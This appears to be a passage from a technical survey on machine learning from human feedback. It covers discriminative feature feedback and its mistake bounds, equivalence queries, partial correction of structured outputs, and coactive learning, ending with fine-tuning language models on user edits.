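The citation makes the teacher's task easier, because the teacher only has to name a feature that separates the new animal from the one the learner cited. Living in water can be such a feature even though it doesn't define fish, since whales live in water too.

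### Groups that a single feature separates

The learner would learn nothing about other animals from a feature that separated only two individuals. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore make a further assumption, known in later papers as the *component model*. The teacher divides all examples into m groups, or components, such as land mammals, marine mammals and bony fish. All members of a group have the same label, though several groups may share a label. For any two groups with different labels, some feature belongs to every member of one and no member of the other, and the teacher always names such a feature. "Lives in water" is allowed as a reply about the seahorse if the teacher puts horses in a group of land mammals, but not if the teacher puts all mammals in one group, since some mammals live in water. The learner doesn't know what the groups are.

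The algorithm keeps an ordered list of rules. Each rule has a remembered example, that example's label and one or more conditions. When a new animal arrives, the learner finds the first rule whose conditions the animal meets, predicts that rule's label and cites its example. If no rule fits, the learner falls back on a default, which is the label of the first example it ever saw. It changes the list only after a mistake:

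- If a rule gave the wrong answer, the learner adds a condition to that rule, excluding animals with the feature that the teacher has just named.
- If the default gave the wrong answer, the learner adds a rule for the new animal at the end of the list. The rule has the correct label and one condition, the feature that the teacher has just named.

Suppose there are four groups (horses, zebras, tigers and lions), each with its own label, and the first example is a horse. The table shows every mistake in one possible run.

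| New animal | Learner's answer | Teacher's reply | Change to the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | Horse, like the first horse | Zebra: it has stripes | New rule: stripes → zebra |
| Tiger | Zebra, like the first zebra | Tiger: it has claws | Longer rule: stripes, no claws → zebra |
| Tiger | Horse, like the first horse | Tiger: it has claws | New rule: claws → tiger |
| Lion | Tiger, like the second tiger | Lion: it has no stripes | Longer rule: claws, stripes → tiger |
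| Lion | Horse, like the first horse | Lion: it has claws | New rule: claws → lion |

After these five mistakes the learner is always right. The rule "claws → lion" would be wrong about tigers, but the tiger rule comes earlier in the list, so it applies first. The learner makes two mistakes on tigers because the algorithm is slightly wasteful. After the first, it repairs the zebra rule but doesn't use the label "tiger".

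We can prove that the learner makes at most m² mistakes by counting conditions. Every mistake adds exactly one condition to the list, so the number of mistakes equals the total number of conditions. The teacher's features apply to whole groups, so each condition in a rule holds for the whole group of the rule's example. A later member of that group therefore meets the conditions of the existing rule and never starts a second one. This limits the list to m rules. Each time a rule gets longer, the new condition permanently excludes at least one other group, so no rule has more than m conditions. The bound doesn't depend on how many features exist, and that number could be infinite.

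For m = 4 groups, the bound is 16 mistakes. *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) gives a variant that lowers it to m(m − 1), or 12. If the teacher uses only k different features, km is also a bound, because a rule never needs the same feature twice. The teacher in the table used only stripes and claws, so this bound is 8.

In general, no algorithm can do much better than m² mistakes, where m is the number of groups. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Dasgupta and Sabato, 2020) proves this with a world in which a coin flip for each pair of groups decides which of two features separates them. Each pair has one animal whose group depends on the flip. A mistake reveals the result of only one flip, and there are m(m − 1)/2 flips, so any learner makes at least m(m − 1)/16 mistakes on average.

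Dasgupta and colleagues also ran the algorithm on a standard data set of 101 animals with 21 yes-or-no features and seven labels. A program stood in for the teacher and picked a distinguishing feature at random each time. Even so, the algorithm made only 14 mistakes before it settled on a list of eight rules and a default, while the bound for nine groups allows 81. This was a single run, meant as an illustration, and it didn't test the list on new animals. The list also isn't easy to read. One rule is "not aquatic → insect", which makes sense only because earlier rules have already dealt with every land animal that doesn't have six legs.

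### Fewer mistakes or less computation?

The component model covers every decision tree. In a decision tree, each example follows a path of yes-or-no questions about its features to a leaf, which holds a label. The examples that reach the same leaf form a group, and for any two leaves, the feature tested where their paths split separates them. The learner therefore makes at most m² mistakes on a tree with m leaves.

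The m² bound on mistakes isn't always lower than the bound for learning from labels. There are fewer than 2¹⁶¹⁴ trees with 100 leaves, 10,000 features and two labels, so the halving algorithm makes at most 1,613 mistakes from labels alone. The m² bound for these trees is 10,000, and it is the smaller of the two only when the number of features passes about 3 × 10²⁹.

But the halving algorithm has to poll 2¹⁶¹⁴ trees before each prediction, which is infeasible, and there may be no fast substitute. In *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, Vardi (2026) proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn trees with at most N leaves over N features from random labelled examples, even if it may return a rule that is not a tree. The proof assumes that there are no subexponential-time attacks of a certain kind on "learning with errors", a problem about noisy equations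 that much of modern cryptography relies on. The best known method for learning these trees takes time N^(O(log N)). With feature feedback, the learner makes at most N² mistakes and only has to scan a list of at most N short rules in each round. So for decision trees, the proven advantage of a distinguishing feature is mostly that it reduces computation.

### The best bound for any kind of teacher

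The m² bound depends on one particular model of how teachers choose features. Bar Oz and colleagues found a way to describe the best possible mistake bound for any such model. They define a teacher as two functions. The first gives every example its label. The second takes a new example and a cited example with a different label, and returns the feature the teacher would name. Two teachers can therefore agree on every label and still name different features. A *teacher class* is a set of teachers, such as the component model with m groups. It corresponds to the hypothesis class in ordinary learning, because the learner knows the class but not which teacher in it is giving the feedback.

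As with labels, the best bound comes from imagining an opponent whose plan is a tree. In Littlestone's tree, each branching point has two branches, one for each label. Here, each branching point holds an example and has one branch for every earlier labelled example the learner could cite, because the teacher may name a different feature depending on the citation. Each branch leads to the opponent's response, which is a label that makes the learner wrong, a feature and the next example. All paths have the same length, and each must agree with at least one teacher in the class. The *DFF dimension* of the class, where DFF stands for discriminative feature feedback, is the depth of the deepest such tree. It also depends on which labelled examples the learner has at the start.

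In the earlier game, a single feature (stripes, an upright mane, a tufted tail or a white belly) distinguished zebras from horses, and an opponent could force two mistakes with labels alone. Suppose the learner starts with a horse with none of these features and a zebra with all four, and every teacher in the class names the deciding feature. The opponent shows an animal with only stripes and an upright mane. If the learner answers "horse" and cites the plain horse, the opponent can declare the animal a zebra but has to name either the stripes or the mane, which reveals the target. If the learner answers "zebra", the opponent can declare it a horse but has to name either the missing tufted tail or the missing white belly, which also reveals the target. Only one teacher fits after the first mistake, so the dimension is 1.

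Bar Oz and colleagues proved that the DFF dimension is the smallest mistake bound a deterministic learner can achieve. No such learner can do better because an opponent can start at the top of the tree and follow whichever branch matches the learner's reply, which forces a mistake at every level. The rules allow this because some teacher agrees with the whole path.

To show that a learner can do this well, they give an algorithm that tracks all the teachers consistent with the feedback so far. For each reply it could give, the algorithm finds the response to a wrong answer that would leave the remaining teachers with the highest dimension. It then picks the reply for which this worst case is lowest. Suppose the dimension is d before a mistake and still d after it. Then the worst case for every other reply must also have been d, since the algorithm chose the reply with the lowest worst case.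 So for each possible reply there is a tree of depth d. Joining these trees under the current example makes a tree of depth d + 1 for the teachers that remained before the mistake, which contradicts their dimension being d. Each mistake therefore lowers the dimension by at least one, so a learner that starts with dimension d makes at most d mistakes.

The theorem limits mistakes, not computing time. For a large class, working out all these dimensions could take far too long.

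### One coordinate of an infinite string

Bar Oz and colleagues describe a problem in which a learner can make unlimited mistakes with labels alone but at most one with feature feedback. Each example is an infinite string of zeros and ones, and the target is a single coordinate. If the target is coordinate 6, the label of every string is its sixth digit.

With labels alone, the opponent begins with the string 010101… and declares the learner's answer wrong. If the learner said 0, the correct label is 1, so the target must be one of the infinitely many even coordinates. The next string has 0 at coordinate 2, 1 at coordinate 4, 0 at coordinate 6 and so on, and the opponent again declares the answer wrong. If the learner said 1, the candidates are now coordinates 2, 6, 10 and so on. Because infinitely many candidates remain after each round, the opponent can repeat this forever. The learner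 is therefore wrong in every round, and the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

Random examples wouldn't solve the learner's problem, although they do when the target is a cut-off on a continuous scale. After any number of labelled strings, there could still be infinitely many wrong coordinates that agree with all of them, and no fixed number of examples is enough for every target.

With feature feedback, the learner starts with two labelled strings, all zeros with label 0 and all ones with label 1. It answers 0 and cites the string of zeros until it makes a mistake. The new string then has a 1 at the target coordinate, and the teacher names that coordinate as the difference. From then on the learner answers with the digit at that coordinate and makes no more mistakes. No learner can guarantee zero mistakes, so the DFF dimension is 1.

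In this example, the feature that the teacher names is the target itself, so the teacher could have stated it before the first round. The example proves that a class can be impossible to learn from labels and still have the smallest possible DFF dimension above zero, but it is a poor guide to how much a distinguishing feature usually saves.

The infinite gap also requires infinitely many coordinates. With a million, it shrinks to 19 mistakes versus one. This is roughly as expected, since naming one coordinate out of a million conveys about 20 bits, while a label conveys at most one.

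The result depends on an assumption about which feature the teacher chooses. The protocol requires only a feature that the new string has and the cited one lacks. If the cited string is all zeros, every 1 in the new string qualifies. If the class includes teachers who may name any qualifying coordinate, the opponent can pick one that reveals nothing about the target, and the number of mistakes is unlimited again. Bar Oz and colleagues show how to build a useless teacher for any label-learning problem. It always names the feature "is this very example", which is true of the new example and false of the cited one. The DFF dimension then equals the Littlestone dimension, so the feedback does not reduce the number of mistakes.

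### One mistake for each feature in the target

A more realistic case lies between these extremes. The component model requires a single feature to separate any two groups with different labels, which can force it to use many groups. Suppose an animal is a zebra if it has at least one of 20 marks and a horse if it has none. A zebra with only the first mark and a zebra with only the second can't belong to the same group, because neither mark separates both of them from a horse. An argument that Dasgupta and Sabato used for a similar case shows that the zebras need 20 groups and the horses one. The bound on mistakes is then 21², or 441, although a learner with labels alone never needs to make more than 20.

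Bar Oz and colleagues therefore analyse a relaxed version of the model. It has R components, each defined by at most M features, and an example belongs to a component if it has all of that component's features. Examples outside every component get a default label, such as "horse". No single feature has to separate whole groups, but the teacher's reply must still come from the target. If the learner mistakes a zebra for a horse, the teacher names a feature of the zebra's component that the cited horse lacks. If the learner mistakes a horse for a zebra, the teacher names a feature of the cited zebra's component that the horse lacks.

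The DFF dimension is then at most RM. The algorithm is a slight variation on the rule list. Each mistake still adds one condition to one rule. There are at most R rules, and every condition comes from the at most M features that define the component. Bar Oz and colleagues also construct a case where the dimension is exactly RM, so the bound can't be improved in general.

For the 20 marks, R is 20 and M is 1, and the bound falls from 441 to 20. This only matches what labels achieve, because every feature in that example might matter and the learner doesn't have to search for the relevant ones. Feature feedback reduces the bound further than labels do when most features are irrelevant. If ten features out of 10,000 matter and any one of them makes an animal a zebra, the halving algorithm guarantees at most 111 mistakes from labels, and feature feedback reduces this to ten. With a million features,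 the halving bound rises, while the bound for feature feedback is still ten.

The infinite string is easier to understand as the case in which R and M are both 1. With a helpful teacher, the learner doesn't have to search for each relevant feature, however many irrelevant ones there are, but may still have to make one mistake for every feature in the target.

With two labels, the targets in the relaxed model are formulas in *disjunctive normal form* (DNF), meaning that an example is positive if it meets all the conditions on at least one of several lists. Vardi's result implies that many such formulas are also computationally hard to learn from labels.

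### What the protocol asks of people

The teacher and the program need a shared vocabulary, because the program has to detect every feature the teacher names. Dasgupta and colleagues expected neural networks to supply many named features. But a network's internal features may not match human words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, and argue that the two need new words to communicate precisely.

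A practical system can use cruder descriptions of features. Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *ALICE*, built an image classifier that finds the pairs of classes it is most likely to confuse and asks an expert how they differ. For two species of gull, the expert might say that one has a black ring near the tip of its bill and the other has a red spot. The program keeps only the word "bill". It crops every training picture of the two gulls to show just the bill, then trains a small classifier for that pair on both the crops and the whole pictures. Liang and colleagues found that one explanation improved accuracy about as much as 13 to 30 extra labelled images. This is probably a better guide to the practical value of a distinguishing feature than the infinite string, though it comes from an older generation of image models. It also doesn't count all the work involved, since another program or more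 human effort is needed to find the bills.

People also have to think of a useful feature, and whether they do depends on how they are asked. Zou, Chaudhuri and Kalai (2015), in *Crowdsourcing Feature Discovery via Adaptively Chosen Comparisons*, asked ten online workers to tag video clips of ten words in American Sign Language, all performed by the same man. Their 33 tags described things like his hair and clothes, and every tag applied equally well to all ten clips. When workers instead saw three clips and named a feature that two of the clips shared, they did describe the signs, but 60 per cent of the answers for random triples were about whether a sign used one hand or two.

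Zou and colleagues therefore chose triples of clips that the features found so far did not distinguish. After 35 questions about a larger set of 100 clips, this method found an average of 24.5 distinct and useful features, compared with 12.5 for random triples and 9 for tagging. These results support two parts of the discriminative protocol, asking for a comparison and asking only when the learner's present rules have failed.

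However, the protocol compares two examples, and pairs did much worse than triples in the same experiment, with an average of 11.5 features. In Zou and colleagues' analysis, comparing two examples is only guaranteed to bring out the most specific features. That could be a problem for the component model, which works best when the teacher names broad ones. A person who compares a seahorse with a horse might mention the seahorse's curled tail, but the learner can infer little about other fish from that. The more specific the features, the more groups the teacher effectively uses. In the extreme case, every animal is its own group and the m² bound is useless.

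Dasgupta and colleagues point out that a "single feature" may be a combination, such as "lives in water and has no lungs", because the bound doesn't depend on the number of features. Allowing combinations makes the assumption easier to satisfy in theory, but the teacher then has to find the right one.

In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (2018), one reviewer objected more broadly that the method seems to shift all the work of building the model to the user. After the researchers replied, the reviewer still found the algorithm too passive but agreed that naming a feature is not much harder than giving a label. Another reviewer thought m² mistakes could be too many for something like film recommendations, where people have many different reasons for their choices.

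Even with a small mistake bound, the teacher can have a lot of work, because they have to check every prediction to find the wrong ones. In the example with ten relevant features, the teacher explains at most ten mistakes. But by the M/T argument, they have to check the predictions for 1,000 random photographs to reach an expected error of 1 per cent.

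## What can be proved when a person fixes only part of an output?

In Angluin's equivalence queries, the learner presents its whole rule and the teacher either confirms it or gives a counterexample, so the teacher doesn't have to check predictions one by one. Partial correction adapts this idea to rules that are too large for anyone to look over.

### Confirming a whole rule

If a teacher correctly confirms a rule in answer to an equivalence query, the rule has no errors, which is an unusually strong guarantee. A learner with a mistake bound of M needs at most M counterexamples to reach such a rule, because each one is an example that its current rule gets wrong.

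However, this assumes that the learner can propose rules from outside the hypothesis class. For example, in one class, each rule labels exactly one combination of 20 features "zebra". The class's mistake bound of 1 relies on starting with the rule that there are no zebras, which is not in the class. If the learner has to propose a rule from the class, it must guess a combination, and the teacher can reply each time that this combination is a horse. Angluin shows that each reply eliminates only one rule, so the learner may need 2²⁰ − 1 queries, more than a million.

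Few real teachers would be so unhelpful. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the choice of counterexample is *symmetric*, meaning that it depends on where the proposed rule and the target disagree, but not on which of the two is the target. A teacher who picks either a random disagreement or the simplest one meets this condition. In the class of single combinations, a wrong guess and the target disagree on exactly two combinations. A random counterexample therefore reveals the target half the time, and the learner needs about two counterexamples on average.

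Braverman and colleagues proved that for any finite class of rules, a learner that proposes only rules from the class can finish after an expected number of queries proportional to its Littlestone dimension. If the teacher points out an error without giving the right label, the bound rises by a factor of about k log k, where k is the number of possible labels.

Dasgupta and Luby have deployed systems in mind, such as a language model that its developers revise after users flag bad responses. But the process ends only when someone confirms the rule, and a lack of complaints doesn't confirm it. In Angluin's poker example, a person can judge a proposed rule that covers about four trillion pairs of hands because the rule fits in one sentence. Dasgupta and Luby point out that a person can't judge a neural network this way, because it is hard to understand, or a clustering of a million points,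 because it is too large to inspect.

Angluin already doubted that experts could answer equivalence queries correctly and suggested a substitute. The learner tests its proposed rule on random labelled examples, treats any error as a counterexample, and stops if it finds none. For the i-th proposal, it is enough to test

(1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2)

examples. For 1 per cent error with 95 per cent confidence, that means 369 examples for the first proposal and 993 for the tenth. The final rule may now have an error of up to 1 per cent, and the teacher is back to labelling examples one at a time.

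### Six species at a time

With partial correction, the teacher responds to several predictions at once but never has to look at the whole rule. In Dasgupta and Luby's main example, the learner is arranging a large set of species in a tree, and the teacher is a biologist. Each round goes like this:

1. The learner picks a tree that agrees with all the feedback so far.
2. It draws a few species at random, such as dolphin, elephant, mouse, rabbit, whale and zebra.
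3. It shows the biologist how its tree relates these six species.
4. If this small tree is right, the biologist accepts it. If not, the biologist fixes one error, for example by saying that the dolphin and the whale belong in a group without the zebra.

Six species form 20 triples (groups of three), and their arrangements together determine the whole tree. A snapshot of six species therefore has 20 parts that the biologist could correct. Accepting the snapshot confirms all 20, while a correction settles only one. The same protocol applies to twelve photographs sorted into two piles, which have 12 parts, and to a series of video frames from a car, each with a proposed driving action.

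Dasgupta gives several reasons for the learner to show the teacher a larger snapshot instead of asking about one triple at a time. A larger snapshot provides more context, is more likely to contain an error, and lets the teacher fix an important error before a minor one. Having a choice of errors might also make the feedback more reliable, though Dasgupta puts a question mark after this reason. The theory addresses a possible drawback, which is that corrections are not a random sample. It doesn't measure how much effort larger snapshots save the teacher.

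### How much the choice of error matters

Dasgupta and Luby illustrate this with a cut-off on a scale from 0 to 1, like the earlier one for how white an animal's coat is. The true cut-off is 0, so every animal is a zebra. The learner starts with a cut-off of 1 and calls every animal a horse. After each correction, it lowers the cut-off to the smallest measurement that the teacher has labelled "zebra".

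If the learner gets the label of one random photograph, the new cut-off is 0.5 on average. Now suppose the learner shows the teacher four random photographs, all with the wrong answer. On average, their measurements are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Correcting the darkest animal is the most informative and lowers the expected cut-off to 0.2. But the most glaring error is the whitest animal, and a teacher who fixes that one lowers the expected cut-off only to 0.8, which is worse than the learner would have done with a single random label.

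The table also shows what happens later, when the cut-off is down to 0.1.

| Feedback in one round | Expected cut-off, starting from 1 | Expected cut-off, starting from 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Label of one random photograph | 0.5 | 0.095 |
| Four photographs, teacher fixes the most informative error | 0.2 | 0.082 |
| Four photographs, teacher fixes the most glaring error | 0.8 | 0.084 |

At this stage it hardly matters which error the teacher chooses to fix, because all four answers are right about two thirds of the time, and when there is an error there is usually only one. Either teacher now moves the cut-off more than three times as far as a random label would, because each teacher checks four photographs for an error. In this example, even the teacher who fixes the most glaring error does better than a random label once the cut-off is below about 0.6.

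### A bound for any choice of corrections

Dasgupta and Luby proved that the learner succeeds no matter how the teacher chooses among the errors. They measure error in two ways. The *whole-output error* is the chance that a random snapshot contains at least one mistake. The *part error* is the chance that a random part of a random snapshot is wrong. If each snapshot has c parts, the whole-output error is at least as large as the part error and at most c times as large. For example, if a tree gets 1 per cent of the triples wrong, between 1 and 20 per cent of its six-species snapshots contain a mistake.

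The main theorem bounds the whole-output error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner holds a rule with whole-output error of at most ε at some point within

2c · ( (2/ε) · ln(|H|/δ) + 1 )

rounds, where |H| is the number of rules in the class. This is proportional to (c/ε) · log(|H|/δ). Another theorem covers the part error. After half that number of rounds, with the same probability, every rule that still agrees with all the feedback has a part error below ε.

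Suppose the learner in the example with a million lists of features sorts twelve random photographs into two piles each round. The theorem requires about 8,100 rounds to guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, a whole-output error (the chance of any mistake in the piles) of at most 10 per cent. Because the photographs are independent, a 10 per cent whole-output error means that about 0.9 per cent of photographs are in the wrong pile. About 1,930 ordinary labels would give the same guarantee.

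Dasgupta and Luby call the theorem a "sanity check" because it shows that a badly chosen series of corrections can't keep the learner from eventually succeeding. It doesn't show that partial correction is better than labelling. When the parts of a snapshot are independent, the bound has the same form as the one for single labels and is only a constant factor larger. It can be worse by a factor of c if the parts are closely related, as neighbouring video frames are.

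### Why the teacher can't neglect an error forever

Suppose a snapshot contains three wrong triples, and the biologist keeps putting off one of them. The learner only uses trees that agree with past feedback, so it never repeats an error the biologist has fixed. If the same six species keep coming up, the biologist eventually has no other errors left to fix. They must then fix the remaining triple, unless the learner's latest tree gets it right, in which case they accept the snapshot and so confirm the triple. This takes at most c visits to a snapshot with c parts, hence the factor c in the bound.

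Most snapshots never come up twice, so the full proof uses probabilities. For each part of each possible snapshot, it keeps a running total of the probability that feedback covers that part. If the learner's output is wrong, the proof adds probability to the totals for the parts the teacher might fix. If the output is right, the teacher's acceptance covers every part, and the proof adds probability to the lowest totals.

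The next step resembles the calculation for random labels. If the totals for the parts a rule gets wrong add up to at least ln(|H|/δ), the chance that the rule still agrees with all the feedback is at most δ/|H|. So with probability at least 1 − δ, no such rule in the class agrees with all the feedback.

This means the learner's current rule can't be wrong about much of what the feedback has already covered well. If the rule has a high error, most of its mistakes must be in parts with low totals, and new feedback raises those totals. The totals can rise only so far, so the learner can't have a high-error rule in every round.

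The theorem doesn't identify the round in which the learner has a good rule, and finding a new tree that fits all the feedback can take a lot of computation. Dasgupta and Luby therefore suggest keeping each rule for enough rounds to estimate its error, even after the teacher finds mistakes in it. In the example with twelve photographs, the learner needs at most 48 rules and tests each for about 340 rounds. This roughly doubles the bound on the total number of rounds, to about 16,200.

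### Can the learner avoid the factor c?

Some combinations of learner and teacher do incur the factor c. In one of Dasgupta and Luby's examples, every animal is again a zebra and the learner is lowering its cut-off. There are only two possible snapshots, each with c photographs. One covers the upper half of the scale, and the other covers the lower half and appears with probability 2ε. The teacher always fixes the most glaring error, so the learner's cut-off moves down past only one photograph at a time. To bring the part error down to ε, the learner has to get halfway through the lower snapshot, which takes c/2 corrections and about c/(4ε) rounds. With 20 photographs per snapshot and ε at 1 per cent, this is 500 rounds, compared with about 100 random labels.

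They also construct a class in which the expected number of rounds is proportional to c · log|H| / (ε · log c). This matches the upper bound except for the factor log c. But the learner in that construction always picks the worst rule that agrees with the feedback, and a learner that chose more carefully could do much better.

The lists of features show how much the choice can matter. Suppose the learner starts with all 20 features on its list and calls an animal a zebra if it has any of them. Its only possible mistake is to call a horse a zebra. Each time the teacher corrects this mistake, the learner removes all of that horse's features from the list, so it needs at most 20 corrections, whichever errors the teacher fixes. Since the photographs are random, the M/T argument applies, and 200 rounds bring the expected whole-output error down to 10 per cent. The general theorem required about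 8,100 rounds, although it gives a high-probability bound rather than an average.

For species trees, the learner could use the halving algorithm, taking a vote among the remaining trees on each triple. There are about 10¹⁸⁴ possible trees with 100 species and two branches at every fork, so the learner needs at most 613 corrections. About 6,130 rounds reduce the expected whole-output error to 10 per cent. The general theorem gives about 342,000 rounds, more than twice the 161,700 triples that 100 species form.

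Polling 10¹⁸⁴ trees directly is impossible, and the winning triples may not fit together into a tree. Braverman and colleagues describe the same problem with rankings, where majority votes may place A above B, B above C and C above A. They expect users to reject such an answer as a hallucination.

### Choosing what to show

When the learner draws snapshots at random, most of them are correct by the end of training, so the teacher mostly accepts them. In *Structural query-by-committee* (Dasgupta and Tosh, 2018), the learner instead looks for snapshots it is unsure about. It gives each candidate structure a probability, starting with a preference such as "compact clusters are more likely". Without such a preference, the number of corrections needed to identify a clustering grows in proportion to the number of items.

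In each round, the learner draws a random snapshot and two random candidates, favoring likelier candidates. It shows the snapshot to the teacher with probability equal to the share of the snapshot's parts on which the two candidates disagree. Otherwise, it draws again.

Suppose the learner is clustering animals and the snapshot is zebra, giraffe, dolphin, whale and seal. The parts are the ten pairs of animals, and each pair either belongs together or does not. One candidate puts the dolphin with the zebra and giraffe, and the other puts it with the whale and seal. They disagree on four of the ten pairs, the ones that include the dolphin, so the learner shows the snapshot with probability 0.4.

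A simpler method would show the teacher every snapshot on which the two candidates disagreed at all. But candidates often differ in minor details of a large snapshot, even when the learner has almost found the target, so the teacher would see many snapshots with little to fix.

The teacher then sees how a third random candidate arranges the snapshot, and corrects or confirms at least one part. The learner rules out candidates that disagree with the feedback, or only lowers their probability if the teacher may be mistaken. Dasgupta and Tosh proved that if there are finitely many candidates and the target starts with nonzero probability, the target's probability tends to 1.

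The proof assumes that, for every part, the teacher's most likely answer is the right one. It also assumes that whenever a snapshot contains an error, the teacher corrects one with at least some fixed probability. Without the second condition, a teacher could keep confirming the parts that are already right, and the learner might never find out about the rest.

This guarantees what happens eventually but sets no limit on how many rounds it takes. Dasgupta and Tosh give separate bounds that depend on how quickly the feedback reduces the learner's uncertainty. Dasgupta and Luby's bound does not apply because it requires random snapshots.

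In experiments with simulated teachers, the method recovered the target clustering of a standard iris flower dataset after a few rounds of feedback, even though the learner had initially favoured other clusterings. The baseline used feedback on random pairs, while the new method used snapshots of ten items and always received a correction, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from choosing uncertain snapshots. A test on handwritten digits isolates that effect better, because both learners received ordinary labels. The learner that chose its own images reached the same error rate with 1,250 labels as the other did with 2,500 random labels.

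### Returning something slightly better

A partial correction gives the right answer for one part of the output. Sometimes a person can only offer an output that is better than the learner's, without knowing whether any part of it is best. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) built a theory around this kind of feedback in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*. In their web search example, the program shows results in the order A, B, C, D, and the user clicks on B and D. The program infers that the user would have preferred B, D, A, C, though some other order may be even better.

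The theory assumes that each output y has a value to the user in context x, such as a search query. This value is a weighted sum of the output's numerical features, written φ(x, y):

U(x, y) = w*·φ(x, y).

The program never sees the value U or the weights w*. It keeps its own weights w and shows the output that scores highest under them. When the user returns a better output ȳ, it updates the weights:

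w ← w + φ(x, ȳ) − φ(x, y).

This is the *preference perceptron*. Its regret in each round is the difference in value between the best possible output y* and the one it showed. To bound this regret, Shivaswamy and Joachims assume that the user's improvement is at least a fraction α of the largest possible improvement, apart from a shortfall ξ:

U(x, ȳ) − U(x, y) ≥ α · ( U(x, y*) − U(x, y) ) − ξ.

For example, if the program's ranking is worth 6, the user's is worth 7 and the best is worth 10, the condition holds with α = 0.25 and no shortfall. After T rounds, the average regret is at most

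(1/(αT)) · Σ ξ_t + 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T),

where R is the largest possible length of φ(x, y).

The proof tracks the length of w and its dot product with w*. Each update adds a vector of length at most 2R. The dot product of this vector with w is never positive, because the program's output already had the highest score under w. So after T rounds the length of w is at most 2R√T. Each update also raises w·w* by exactly the value of the user's improvement. Since w·w* is at most ‖w‖‖w*‖, the improvements add up to at most 2R‖w*‖√T, and the assumption about α turns this into a bound on regret.

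This argument holds for contexts in any order, so the examples don't need to be random. Weaker feedback requires more rounds for the same guarantee. If R and ‖w*‖ are both 1 and there is no shortfall, average regret is guaranteed to be at most 0.05 after 1,600 rounds when the user always returns the best output. If α is only 0.25, the same guarantee takes 25,600 rounds.

Shivaswamy and Joachims also proved that no algorithm can improve on 1/√T in general, but their example adds a new feature in every round. If the number of features d is fixed, the total regret can stay bounded over any number of rounds. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that makes larger changes to the weights in directions that earlier feedback has not yet tested. If all the vectors have length at most 1, the outputs it shows fall short of the user's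 choices by at most about 21d in total. The user only has to return something at least as good as what the program showed.

If there is no shortfall, dividing by α turns this into a bound on regret against the best outputs. With ten features, the bound falls below the preference perceptron's only after about 10,800 rounds, and with 1,000 features only after about 108 million rounds.

*Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) shows that if the user always returns the best output, the expected total regret can be proportional to √d, where d is the number of features, and that no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The constant in the proof is about two million, and the algorithm is far too slow to use for large d. The result matters mainly because it settles how regret has to grow with d.

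### Does the user improve the output enough?

Without an assumption like the one about α, the program can only learn to match the user. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (2026) defines the regret against the best options as how far the program falls short of the user's choices, which a learning algorithm can reduce, plus how far those choices fall short of the best, which it can't.

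Shivaswamy and Joachims's bound always holds, because a large enough ξ can account for any feedback, but it may be too loose to be useful. Suppose α is 0.25 and the user doesn't correct outputs within 0.2 of the best. The shortfall ξ can then be 0.05 in every round, which makes the first term of the bound 0.05/0.25, or 0.2. The program may stay 0.2 below the best forever because the user no longer corrects it.

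To test whether clicks reveal better rankings, Shivaswamy and Joachims used data from 16 students who had answered ten questions using Google. They moved each student's clicked results to the top of the list, then compared the old and new lists using relevance judgments from five other people. The new list was better for about 60 per cent of the queries and worse for about 10 per cent. For most of the rest, the list hadn't changed. Clicks remained informative when the students had unknowingly received the top ten results in reverse order. This is good evidence that clicks usually point to an improvement, but the study didn't estimate α, so it doesn't show how quickly a program would learn from them.

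In simulations with a search data set, the researchers made the user's feedback satisfy the condition exactly, and the regret fell towards zero. The regret with α = 0.1 was much less than ten times the regret with α = 1, partly because the simulated user often improved the ranking by more than the condition required. When the simulated user instead followed people's actual relevance ratings, the regret levelled off above zero, because no weighted sum of the features could reproduce those ratings perfectly. For most of that run, the preference perceptron still had lower regret than a ranking SVM retrained as feedback came in. It also took about 30 minutes to run, compared with 20 hours for the SVM.

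## How do edits and interventions train language models and robots?

People who use a language model to write often correct its drafts because they need the finished text. Each correction gives the model's developers a pair of texts, the draft and the corrected version, at no extra cost. Shivaswamy and Joachims's theory of coactive learning applies to this kind of feedback. People also correct robots by pushing an arm or taking over the controls.

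### Three readings of one edit

Suppose a user asks a model to announce a change of date. The model drafts "The meeting has been moved to Tuesday", and the user changes this to "The meeting is now on Tuesday". *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to train on such an edit. Here x is the request, y is the draft and y′ is the edited version. The model is a *policy*, a rule for what a system does or writes in each situation, and π(y | x) is the probability that policy π answers x with y.

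The simplest way is to treat the edited version as a text to imitate. Training then maximises the average log-probability of the edited versions:

(1/n) Σ_i log π(y′_i | x_i).

This is ordinary supervised learning with y′ as the label.

The edit also shows that the user preferred y′ to y. Direct preference optimisation, a common method for training on comparisons, maximises

(1/n) Σ_i log σ( β log [π(y′_i | x_i) / π_ref(y′_i | x_i)] − β log [π(y_i | x_i) / π_ref(y_i | x_i)] ).

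Here π_ref is the original model that wrote the drafts, β is a constant and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Before training, both ratios are 1 and σ is 0.5. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the edited version and halves that of the draft, σ rises to 0.8. The objective depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can improve even if the edited version becomes less likely, as long as the draft's probability falls by a larger factor.

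Finally, the amount of editing is a cost. Misra and colleagues measure it by the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the draft into the edited version. In the example, the user replaced three words and deleted one, so the cost c is 4. Developers first train a cost model f to predict the cost of a draft, by minimising

(1/n) Σ_i ( f(x_i, y_i) − c_i )².

They then train the policy to minimise the average, over the texts it writes, of

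f̄(x, y) + β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

The function f̄ is deliberately pessimistic. It gives the highest cost predicted by any of the cost models that fit the data about equally well, so the policy gains nothing from producing odd texts that no user has ever edited. The second term penalises the policy for differing from the original model.

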